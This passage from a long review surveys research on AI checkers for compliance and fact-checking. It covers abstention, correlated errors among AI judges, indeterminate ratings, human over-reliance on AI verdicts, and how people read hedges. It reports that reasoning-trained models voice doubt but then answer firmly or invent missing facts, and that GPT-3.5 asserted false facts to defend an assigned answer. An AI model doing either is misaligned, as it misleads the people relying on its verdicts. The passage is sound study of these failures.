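| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| JEV | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Gemini and the other generative models write text, while the Decider and JEV return probabilities. JEV was the most cautious of the ten models, but it also abstained on a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of each error. A lawyer who cites the wrong case may face court sanctions, while an unnecessary abstention means one more search. The lawyer can also adjust the threshold for abstaining if the model returns a probability for "none", but this was not possible with the generative models in the main test, which gave only an answer.

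All ten models were inexpensive. The generative ones had to reply with just the key of an option, and they ran at their lowest reasoning settings, except for GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting. The results show what a cheap, fast citation check might do, but the strongest current models could do much better with time to reason.

The opposite error appears in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, by Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). They gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a conclusion that was definitely true or false. When the prompt also offered "Unknown" as an answer, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell from 79% to 60%. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the irrelevant word as a placeholder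 for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four other options made little difference.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and asked the models the skipped questions again. The models got about 66% right, which the paper takes as evidence that they could answer after all. However, that is only a little better than the 50% they would get by guessing. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third. Accuracy also fell partly because the scoring counts every abstention as a mistake. When the models could abstain, they were right on about 91% of the questions they answered, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. An organisation that wants few wrong verdicts might therefore prefer to let them abstain.

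The explanations for abstaining were much less useful. The experimenters asked the models why they had abstained, and at least 94.6% of the explanations described the problem as unanswerable, although every problem had an answer. If a compliance checker did the same, the officer would write to companies for documents that were already in the file. Adding an "unknown" option changes a model's behaviour by itself, so developers should test a checker with the same options it will have in use. In a separate comparison of models from one family, the larger ones were less likely to abstain needlessly.

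*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that extra training in reasoning made models less likely to abstain when they should. It used more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, including some that rest on a false premise or lack a necessary fact. In one, the model must work out how much of a drug to give a dog from the dose per kilogram, without knowing the dog's weight. Versions of two models with the extra training abstained 24% less often on average than the versions without it. They often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a firm answer, or made up the missing fact.

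Letting one of these models reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewarded definite, correct answers and so taught the models to answer rather than abstain. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model. However, this evidence is old for the field. It comes from two pairs of models from 2024 and 2025, and results for a third reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, were mixed. Demir found that cheap models from 2026 still answer when they should abstain, but did not vary how much they reasoned.

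The doubts in a checker's reasoning may matter more than its final answer. For example, a compliance checker might write that the file lacks the contractor list and then pass the company anyway. A developer could have a program escalate any file where the checker's reasoning mentions a missing document. This would also produce false alarms, because models that reason at length often raise doubts and then resolve them.

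### When a second checker makes the same mistake

If a checker cannot recognise its own errors, another checker that makes different errors might. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the study compared their scores with human scores.

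In the most revealing test, Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts scored on a graded scale, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same texts. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched JEV's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have matched. More expensive models from the same three companies matched JEV's wrong answer 95% of the time. The pattern was weaker for the Decider, with the three language models repeating 86.5% of its most confident errors.

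At JEV's rate, if the officer's checker is confidently wrong on 25 files, a second checker will disagree on only one of them, while an independent checker would disagree on about 12. The officer would also trust the other 24 wrong verdicts more, because two systems now agree on them.

Many of these "errors" are open to dispute, though. Of JEV's 72 most confident errors on texts that several people had scored, 62 were on texts where the human raters disagreed. The AI judges may have matched the human minority. That could explain much of the agreement, but not on texts where the human raters were unanimous.

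A second opinion did better on the legal questions, which have a definite answer. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when the Decider gave the same one, and sent all other cases to a person. The share of questions ending in a wrong citation fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while the share sent to a person even though the correct holding was available rose from 3% to 12.7%. The extra model added about 1% to the cost. Disagreement was a useful warning, but about half the wrong citations remained because both models chose the same one.

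This is compatible with the 96%, which covers only the most confident errors. The language models repeated JEV's errors on the graded scales more often than chance when all of those errors are counted, usually by 19 to 34 percentage points. A second checker mainly catches errors that the first made with low confidence, and a confidence threshold alone would have caught some of those.

AI reviewers also overlap more than human reviewers in the points they raise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists examined 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of that overlap may be agreement on real faults. Still, an editor will probably learn less from adding a third AI reviewer than from adding another person,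 even though the best AI reviewer's individual criticisms scored higher than those of the top-rated human on each paper.

### Cases with no single right verdict

All of these measurements assume that someone knows the right verdict. That is reasonable when checking for a missing signature. But two careful people may disagree about whether a safeguard is "adequate" or a comment "toxic", or one person may find both answers defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call such rating tasks indeterminate and show that this indeterminacy can lead an organisation to choose the wrong checker.

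The trouble begins when a test forces people to pick one answer. Imagine 100 safeguards, of which 60 have a clear answer and 40 could reasonably go either way. Human raters who must choose give the company the benefit of the doubt and call all 40 adequate. The organisation then compares two checkers with the human answers:

| | Matches on the 60 clear cases | Matches on the 40 open cases | Total |
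|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checker | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Lenient checker | 45 | 40 | 85 |

The lenient checker wins easily, although it made 15 real mistakes and the strict one made none. The strict checker disagreed with the raters only on the open cases. If the raters could mark every answer they considered reasonable, the test would distinguish these disagreements from real mistakes.

In an experiment on toxic comments with five commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extended the comparison to 11 tasks and nine models and reported a maximum loss of 31%. Both figures are worst cases, and the loss would be small on tasks where people rarely disagree.

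A checker's confidence is also harder to interpret when the question has no definite answer. If a checker gives a 50% chance that a safeguard is adequate, it may have failed to understand the file, or it may have correctly predicted that half of experts would approve the safeguard. In the first case, the officer can read the file or pass it to a better checker. In the second, someone has to decide what "adequate" means.

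Peer review shows how large the disagreement can be. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recounts that one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. The committees agreed more than they would have by chance, since if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the other would have rejected three-quarters of those. But even a checker that perfectly reproduced one committee's decisions would have only about half of its acceptances confirmed by the other. If "right" means that another committee would accept the paper, this checker should not be 90% confident in an "accept" verdict, however well it has read the paper.

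An AI reviewer may give the same paper different scores on different runs. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang's team had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers, so the headline wrongly presents this figure as the rate of drift. Two other OpenAI models did so for only about a third of papers. Most changes were small, and for at least 91.5% of papers the scores stayed within one point of each other.

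A one-point change in score can reverse the verdict on a paper close to the acceptance line, but not on one far above or below it. An editor who runs the model once sees a single definite score in either case. Ten runs would show which papers are too close to call, though ten identical scores could still be wrong.

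## What people do with a verdict and with evidence alone

The person who reads a checker's output is often the last one who can catch a confident mistake. An officer who reads "fail" starts with a conclusion instead of having to reach one by reading three quotations from the file. Several research teams have tested how much this difference matters by giving people the same cases with different kinds of AI help.

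Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, made an early comparison of this kind. They asked 80 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, such as that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. Some participants saw only the claim, some also got ten passages from Wikipedia, and some got a short explanation from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, that included its verdict. The table shows how often they judged correctly, split by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for people who never saw it:

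| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| AI verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |

Participants had almost the same overall accuracy with passages as with explanations, but explanations took them about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The explanations also led people to repeat the AI's errors. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably weren't checking doubtful ones more closely. Those who resisted a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

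People given both the passages and the explanation were no more accurate than people given the passages alone, and they took slightly longer. Another group read two AI explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, an arrangement close to Miller's evaluative AI. They were right 56% of the time when the AI's ordinary verdict was wrong, but only 73% when that verdict was right. The model sometimes invented facts to support the wrong answer. When asked to defend a claim that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers, it stated that he did, though he ranked fifth.

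GPT-3.5's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. Someone who accepted all of them would have been more accurate than the average person in either the passage group or the explanation group.

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, tested a task closer to a compliance officer's. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. To check them, one group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched each answer's wording, and a third had an AI-written explanation.

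Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. The groups made different errors, though. Perfect judgment would have meant accepting the 70% of answers that were right. Participants accepted 71.5% with the article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanation.

These averages are enough to estimate each kind of error. If *r* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones, then

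acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*).

Solving for each group gives these approximate figures, shown with the average time people took when they judged correctly:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 |

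People with the explanation accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers, while people with the paragraphs rejected about one in six of its right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may reject an answer when the excerpts are too short to confirm it. The effect was strongest for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article.

Which group did better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Out of 1,000 answers, people with the paragraphs would accept about 58 wrong ones and reject 111 right ones, while people with the explanation would accept 179 wrong ones and reject 13 right ones. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as in the earlier example of selective checking, the explanation group's errors would do about 2.6 times as much harm in total.

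The experiment probably exaggerates how far an honest checker would mislead people. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The model sometimes objected anyway, and the researchers left those objections in, but a checker free to reject bad answers would have objected more often.

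### When the checker is unsure

Both experiments gave people both easy and hard cases, but a selective checker would send them only the cases it was unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested that arrangement at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

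The checker, built on the now-superseded model Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format. They took the most common verdict as the checker's answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

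The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers without help were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote, although an appendix gives the majority figure as 84.7%. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human vote on these 280 sentences and the checker's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

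They then varied the help that people received, using ten separate groups of about 72 people each:

- One group had no help.
- One saw the checker's web searches and their results.
- One saw those results and the quotations that the checker had selected.
- Six saw different combinations that included the checker's reasoning, verdict or confidence.
- One saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

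On the 280 doubtful sentences, only the group with search results and quotations did significantly better than the group with no help, at 73.3% against 67.3%. Here is how that group compares with one that also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict:

| What people saw | Checker right | Checker wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
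| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Quotations alone helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but did serious harm when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

A checker can gather good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, which may be why the quotations remained useful when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues did not separate out the cases where the evidence itself was bad. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, accuracy was much lower when the passages lacked a sentence people needed.

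Verdicts caused statistically significant over-reliance when people also saw the checker's reasoning or its confidence, but not when they saw the verdict alone. This does not show that a bare verdict is harmless, because the largest estimated harm among the formats without a significant effect was almost as large as the harm from a verdict with a confidence figure (0.343 against 0.356 on the statistical model's scale).

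People who read the two opposing outputs were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people with no help. The outputs didn't help when the checker was right or hurt when it was wrong, so people may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in any other format. Every kind of help also made people slower, and search results and quotations slowed them more than most, so evidence reports may not save reviewers time.

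### How accurate a checker must be before its verdict helps

All three experiments found the same trade-off. Compared with evidence alone, a verdict with reasons makes people more accurate when the checker is right and less accurate when it is wrong. If *G* is the gain when the checker is right and *L* the loss when it is wrong, showing the verdict raises accuracy overall only if the checker is right more often than

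*L* / (*G* + *L*).

The estimates are surprisingly close:

| Experiment | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 8 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Jain and colleagues | 6.7 points | 19 points | 74% |
| Irons and colleagues | 14 points | 40 points | 74% |

The house-price experiment described earlier gave about 76%. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the tasks and models differed and each figure has a wide margin of error. The formula also weights false passes and false fails equally.

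Still, given these figures, a checker should probably report differently depending on how sure it is. On the officer's 1,000 files, a "pass" is right 99.5% of the time, far above the break-even point, while a "fail" is right 54% of the time, well below it. The officer would do better to receive the 917 passes as verdicts and the 83 fails as evidence reports. Jain and colleagues found some support for this. On sentences where the checker was more confident, some formats that showed more of its output worked better than quotations alone.

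### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of crowd workers, who by then had more practice at checking facts. On the doubtful sentences, people without help were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

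Experienced people may already know how to find the evidence themselves. Quotations might therefore help a new compliance officer for the first few months and then hardly at all. A verdict on doubtful files could start to do harm as the officer's own judgement improves.

The study's best result came when several people saw the quotations and voted on each doubtful sentence. The combined system then reached 91.3%, two points more than with unassisted votes. But some of those voters had taken part in earlier rounds. In the final round, the system reached 90.3% with unassisted votes and 90.5% with votes from people who saw quotations, so practice may explain much of the two-point gain too.

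Voting mattered more than the quotations. In the round that produced the 91.3%, individuals who saw quotations were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, but their majority vote was right on 84.5%. An office with one reviewer per file would not get the benefit of voting.

### When people are worse than the checker

Rishub Jain also led a follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tried the approach on other kinds of work. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required expert knowledge of science, some required reading a long document, and others asked whether an AI in a conversation was deceiving someone. The study used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

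On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%. That is about four more correct answers than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from luck. Dividing the questions could add little because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of them. The AI's confidence did not identify those questions, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

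The results on doubtful cases also differed from DeepMind's, where people outperformed the checker on the cases it was unsure about. Here, on 122 doubtful questions, people without help were right 28.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 37.7%, so passing those questions to people would have made the results worse.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the AI was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. They tended to fixate on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. Offering two answers therefore did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes.

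In another version, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but lowered it by about 42 points on hard science questions and made no difference on deception. Each source supplied only a handful of questions. On deception, the AI had divided up the wrong thing. For a conversation about gardening, the smaller questions might cover whether the gardening advice was sound, but never whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. An evidence report arranged under the wrong headings could leave out the main question in the same way.

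### Whether people open the evidence

Evidence can help only if people look at it, and *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could click to open in the same window. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims.

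Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The share who opened everything was 83% among people who saw only the verdict and certainty, but adding an explanation reduced it to between 55% and 57%. Explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. The explanations discussed specific parts of the documents, which may have made mistakes easier to spot.

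People opened sources far less often in earlier studies. Warren and colleagues report that participants in the experiments behind *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and they cite a rate of about 7% in a study of health questions. Those sources were links to outside websites, while Warren and colleagues kept the evidence in the same window. That probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks differed too, because their participants had to imagine that they were about to publish a fact-check. For the compliance officer, the lesson is that a report should contain the relevant lines of the contractor list, with the date, and not just a link to the page.

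A click does not show that someone read or understood the document. This experiment also can't show what people do without a verdict, because every group saw one. There is a small hint in its pilot, where Warren and colleagues at first asked people only whether each claim was true. The first three testers concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question to get people to engage with the AI.

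Sources can also affect people who never open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that listing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones, although few people clicked on the sources. The researchers had selected accurate, good-quality sources, and Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' reputation explains much of the effect. If so, a checker that attached reputable but irrelevant sources might reassure people just as well.

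Warren and colleagues removed source names from their documents, and participants looked for other signs of quality. Many treated statistics as a sign of reliability, though a statistic is only as reliable as its source. An evidence report should therefore name its sources and include enough of each document for readers to judge the figures in context.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people reviewing an AI's suggestions for hospital shift plans. When the suggestions came with explanations, people looked more at the explanations and less at the plan they were deciding about. They did not accept significantly more suggestions or feel more confident, but they seem to have done less checking of their own.

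### Verdicts with and without reasons

In most of the fact-checking experiments, people who saw a verdict also read an argument for it, so it is hard to tell which influenced them. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, separates the two in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 students screened 48 real applications to a 2024 competition on fair access to healthcare. They had two and a half minutes per application, about as long as the compliance officer would have for each file if every file needed a decision.

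OpenAI's GPT-4, since superseded, had judged each application against five criteria. Screeners worked without AI, with its pass or fail recommendations, or with the recommendations and a written reason for each. They could read the full application every time. The results were:

| What screeners saw | Agreed with the AI | Passed the application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54% | 68% |
| Recommendation | 73% | 62% |
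| Recommendation and reasons | 75% | 57% |

The recommendation alone accounted for most of the rise in agreement. Adding reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application on a subjective criterion, where it made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation. This fits the earlier distinction between verification and judgement, since a screener can check a factual claim against the application but has little to check a fluent opinion about quality against.

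GPT-4 itself passed only 42% of the applications, partly because the researchers had required 75% confidence on every criterion. They chose that figure because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half. The AI therefore moved screeners towards a threshold the researchers had set, as supporters of evidence reports fear.

More agreement would be an improvement if GPT-4 was right. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper by the same team, reports that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. Reasons made screeners comply more but did not improve their decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with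 reasons did not. In that version, reasons also led screeners to reject more applications that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

This is good evidence for issuing verdicts, since a plain "pass" or "fail" helped people with real work. It also suggests that having the model defend a verdict may not make it safer. The experiment had no group that saw evidence without a recommendation, so it cannot show whether evidence alone would have worked better than a verdict. The model also gave its reasons in its own words, whereas a quotation from the application would have given screeners something to check.

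### Crowd workers and professionals

Five of these studies, by Si, Jain, Xu, Warren, Irons and their colleagues, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most participants spent minutes on a case and an hour or two on the whole task, and they faced no consequences if they let an error through. A compliance officer, by contrast, knows the rules, sees the same kinds of file every week and may have to answer for a mistake.

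Low stakes are probably not the whole explanation for over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus on offer, people without AI help did better on the sentences the checker had got wrong, but people who saw its reasoning and verdict still accepted its wrong verdicts.

Expertise might help more, but there is little evidence. In the MIT Solve experiment, recommendations influenced experts and students to about the same extent overall. The experts were people who worked for, funded or reviewed for the organisation, and they were judging new ideas, not applying a fixed rule. The clinicians in the simulated emergencies described earlier benefited from a summary with a recommendation. None of these experiments followed professionals through months of ordinary work, when habit may matter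 more than the format of a report. "When human approval becomes a rubber stamp" covers that problem.

The AI models are also out of date. A current checker would probably be above the 70% to 76% break-even point on many more cases, which strengthens the argument for showing its verdict. But its remaining errors may be harder to notice. In 2023, people often caught GPT-3.5's errors because its explanation contradicted its verdict, and a better model is less likely to contradict itself.

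## How people read a hedged or undecided verdict

When a checker makes a coherent but wrong argument, a hedge may be the reader's only warning. A verdict of "probably fails" gives the reader a conclusion to work from and a reason to look again, but it helps only if the reader takes the words to mean roughly the probability the checker calculated.

### One word, many probabilities

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people to assign probabilities to phrases in sentences from US intelligence reports. US intelligence agencies define "likely" as 55% to 80%. Participants' best estimates for the word averaged 73%, inside that range, but the standard deviation was 13 points. A reader one standard deviation from the average would therefore take "likely" to mean 60% or 86%.

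In the earlier example, the regulator's official should fine the agency only if the chance of a breach is above 75%. If the report calls a breach "likely", an official who takes that to mean 60% will ask for more documents, and one who takes it to mean 86% will impose the fine. Interpretations of negative phrases vary more, with a standard deviation of 21 points for "unlikely", so "likely to be in breach" is probably safer wording than "unlikely to comply".

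Official definitions differ too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 60% to 90% at NATO and 66% to 100% at the UN's climate panel. A breach with an 85% chance is "likely" on all three scales but above the range for "likely" on the American scale.

Readers interpret a phrase such as "likely" much more as intended when its numerical range is printed beside it. Wintle and colleagues measured how much each reader's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the range followed in brackets. Putting the definitions behind a link or under the mouse pointer raised the overlap only to about 40%, and fewer than half of the people offered these options used them. A compliance report should therefore always include the range, as in "likely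 breach (55–80%)", although this won't make a bad estimate more accurate.

Verbal hedges can also imply advice. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effect was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. "There is some chance that the agency complied" and "it is not certain that the agency complied" could describe the same file, but the first encourages the officer to close it and the second to investigate. A verbal hedge can therefore influence the threshold the officer is supposed to set.

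### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Some had no AI help. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. One of these groups saw answers that never hedged. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

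| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 33% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 48% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 40% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that checkers should write "I".

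First-person hedges may also have made people doubt the whole system. People who saw them were less willing to use it in future than people in either of the other two AI groups. In the impersonal group, doubt was more clearly concentrated on the hedged answers. People there agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of the rest, compared with 73% and 80% in the first-person group. The officer needs a hedge that lowers trust in the verdict on one file without lowering trust in the verdicts on the other 999.

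The gain in accuracy also needs care, because the experimenters placed the hedges at random. A hedge therefore carried no information about whether the answer was right, and people did better mainly because they relied less on an AI that was wrong half the time. The study's exploratory figures allow a rough estimate of when such a hedge is worth adding. In the first-person group, accuracy was 8.4 points higher on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the AI was wrong, and 3.7 points lower when it was right. A hedge then helps on balance only if the answer's chance of being right is below

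8.4 / (8.4 + 3.7) ≈ 70%.

The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives about 57%. The officer's checker is right on 54% of its fails, so either kind of hedge might help on those verdicts. Its passes are right 99.5% of the time, so a routine warning on each would mostly waste the officer's time.

Small changes of wording also matter. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact gaps are uncertain. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of how people read 35 common expressions to choose a model's hedges. This should bring the average reading closer to the model's confidence, but individual readers will still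 interpret the same hedge differently.

### Long answers sound more certain

Without a hedge, readers have to guess how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people guess. In its experiments, 301 people read AI answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had calculated internally.

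The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did this less well, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally thought the models more accurate than they were. The explanations left out useful information about the models' errors that the probabilities contained. A checker that reasons at length before its verdict may have less of this information to report, because its internal probability can be uninformative.

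Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain, but also when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for the longest explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 for a nine-word statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". An officer may likewise trust a doubtful finding more if three paragraphs of argument follow the hedge.

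When the researchers kept only the responses whose hedges matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were much closer to the models' real accuracy. But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge is more useful to an officer who can phone the agency for a missing document than to one who can only reread the checker's argument.

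### What "unsure" does to belief

An undecided verdict does not always leave readers undecided. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact-check of each headline by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5:

| Headline | AI: true | AI: false | AI: unsure |
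|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| False | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The AI's fact-checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When the AI was unsure about a false headline, people's belief in it rose by 9 percentage points (confidence interval about 2 to 16) and their willingness to share it by about 10.

This result rests on only two headlines, and the wording of the undecided replies may have contributed to it. Those replies often opened with "It is possible that" and put the model's lack of information second, so a reader who stopped at the first clause would have learned only that the headline was possible.

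The table also shows that an "unsure" reply was evidence that a headline was true. The AI was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines (65%) and 2 of the 20 false ones (10%), a likelihood ratio of 6.5 in favour of truth. Someone who knew this record would have been right to believe a headline more after an "unsure" reply. Participants did not have the record, and DeVerna and colleagues reported no significant rise in belief for the 13 true headlines, so this reasoning probably doesn't explain the result. The officer, however, can keep such a record. If the checker recognises obvious breaches and is unsure mainly about sound files with untidy paperwork, an abstention is evidence that the file should pass.

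An undecided label can also lower belief in a claim. In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, Park, Park and colleagues (2021) showed 11,145 young Americans unproven rumours with labels from imaginary fact-checkers. "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" had little effect on belief compared with no label. "Lack of Evidence" lowered belief by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, to nearly the same level as "Mostly False".

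A compliance report could mislead in this way without stating anything untrue. If its verdict is "no evidence of earlier notice", the officer may conclude that the agency gave no notice. In the Korean system described at the start, a missing record does not count as a breach.

"Not enough evidence" can also mean that nobody has looked for any. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, labelled nearly half of a set of claims "Not Enough Evidence" when it had only its training to rely on. A checker that reports missing evidence should list the files and websites it searched.

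### Announcing an escalation

A checker that escalates a file can still show the reviewer its best guess. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether it should. They asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images on which an AI filter had been unsure enough to defer to a human. The messages beside the images varied, and accuracy varied with them:

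| Message | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| "Deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

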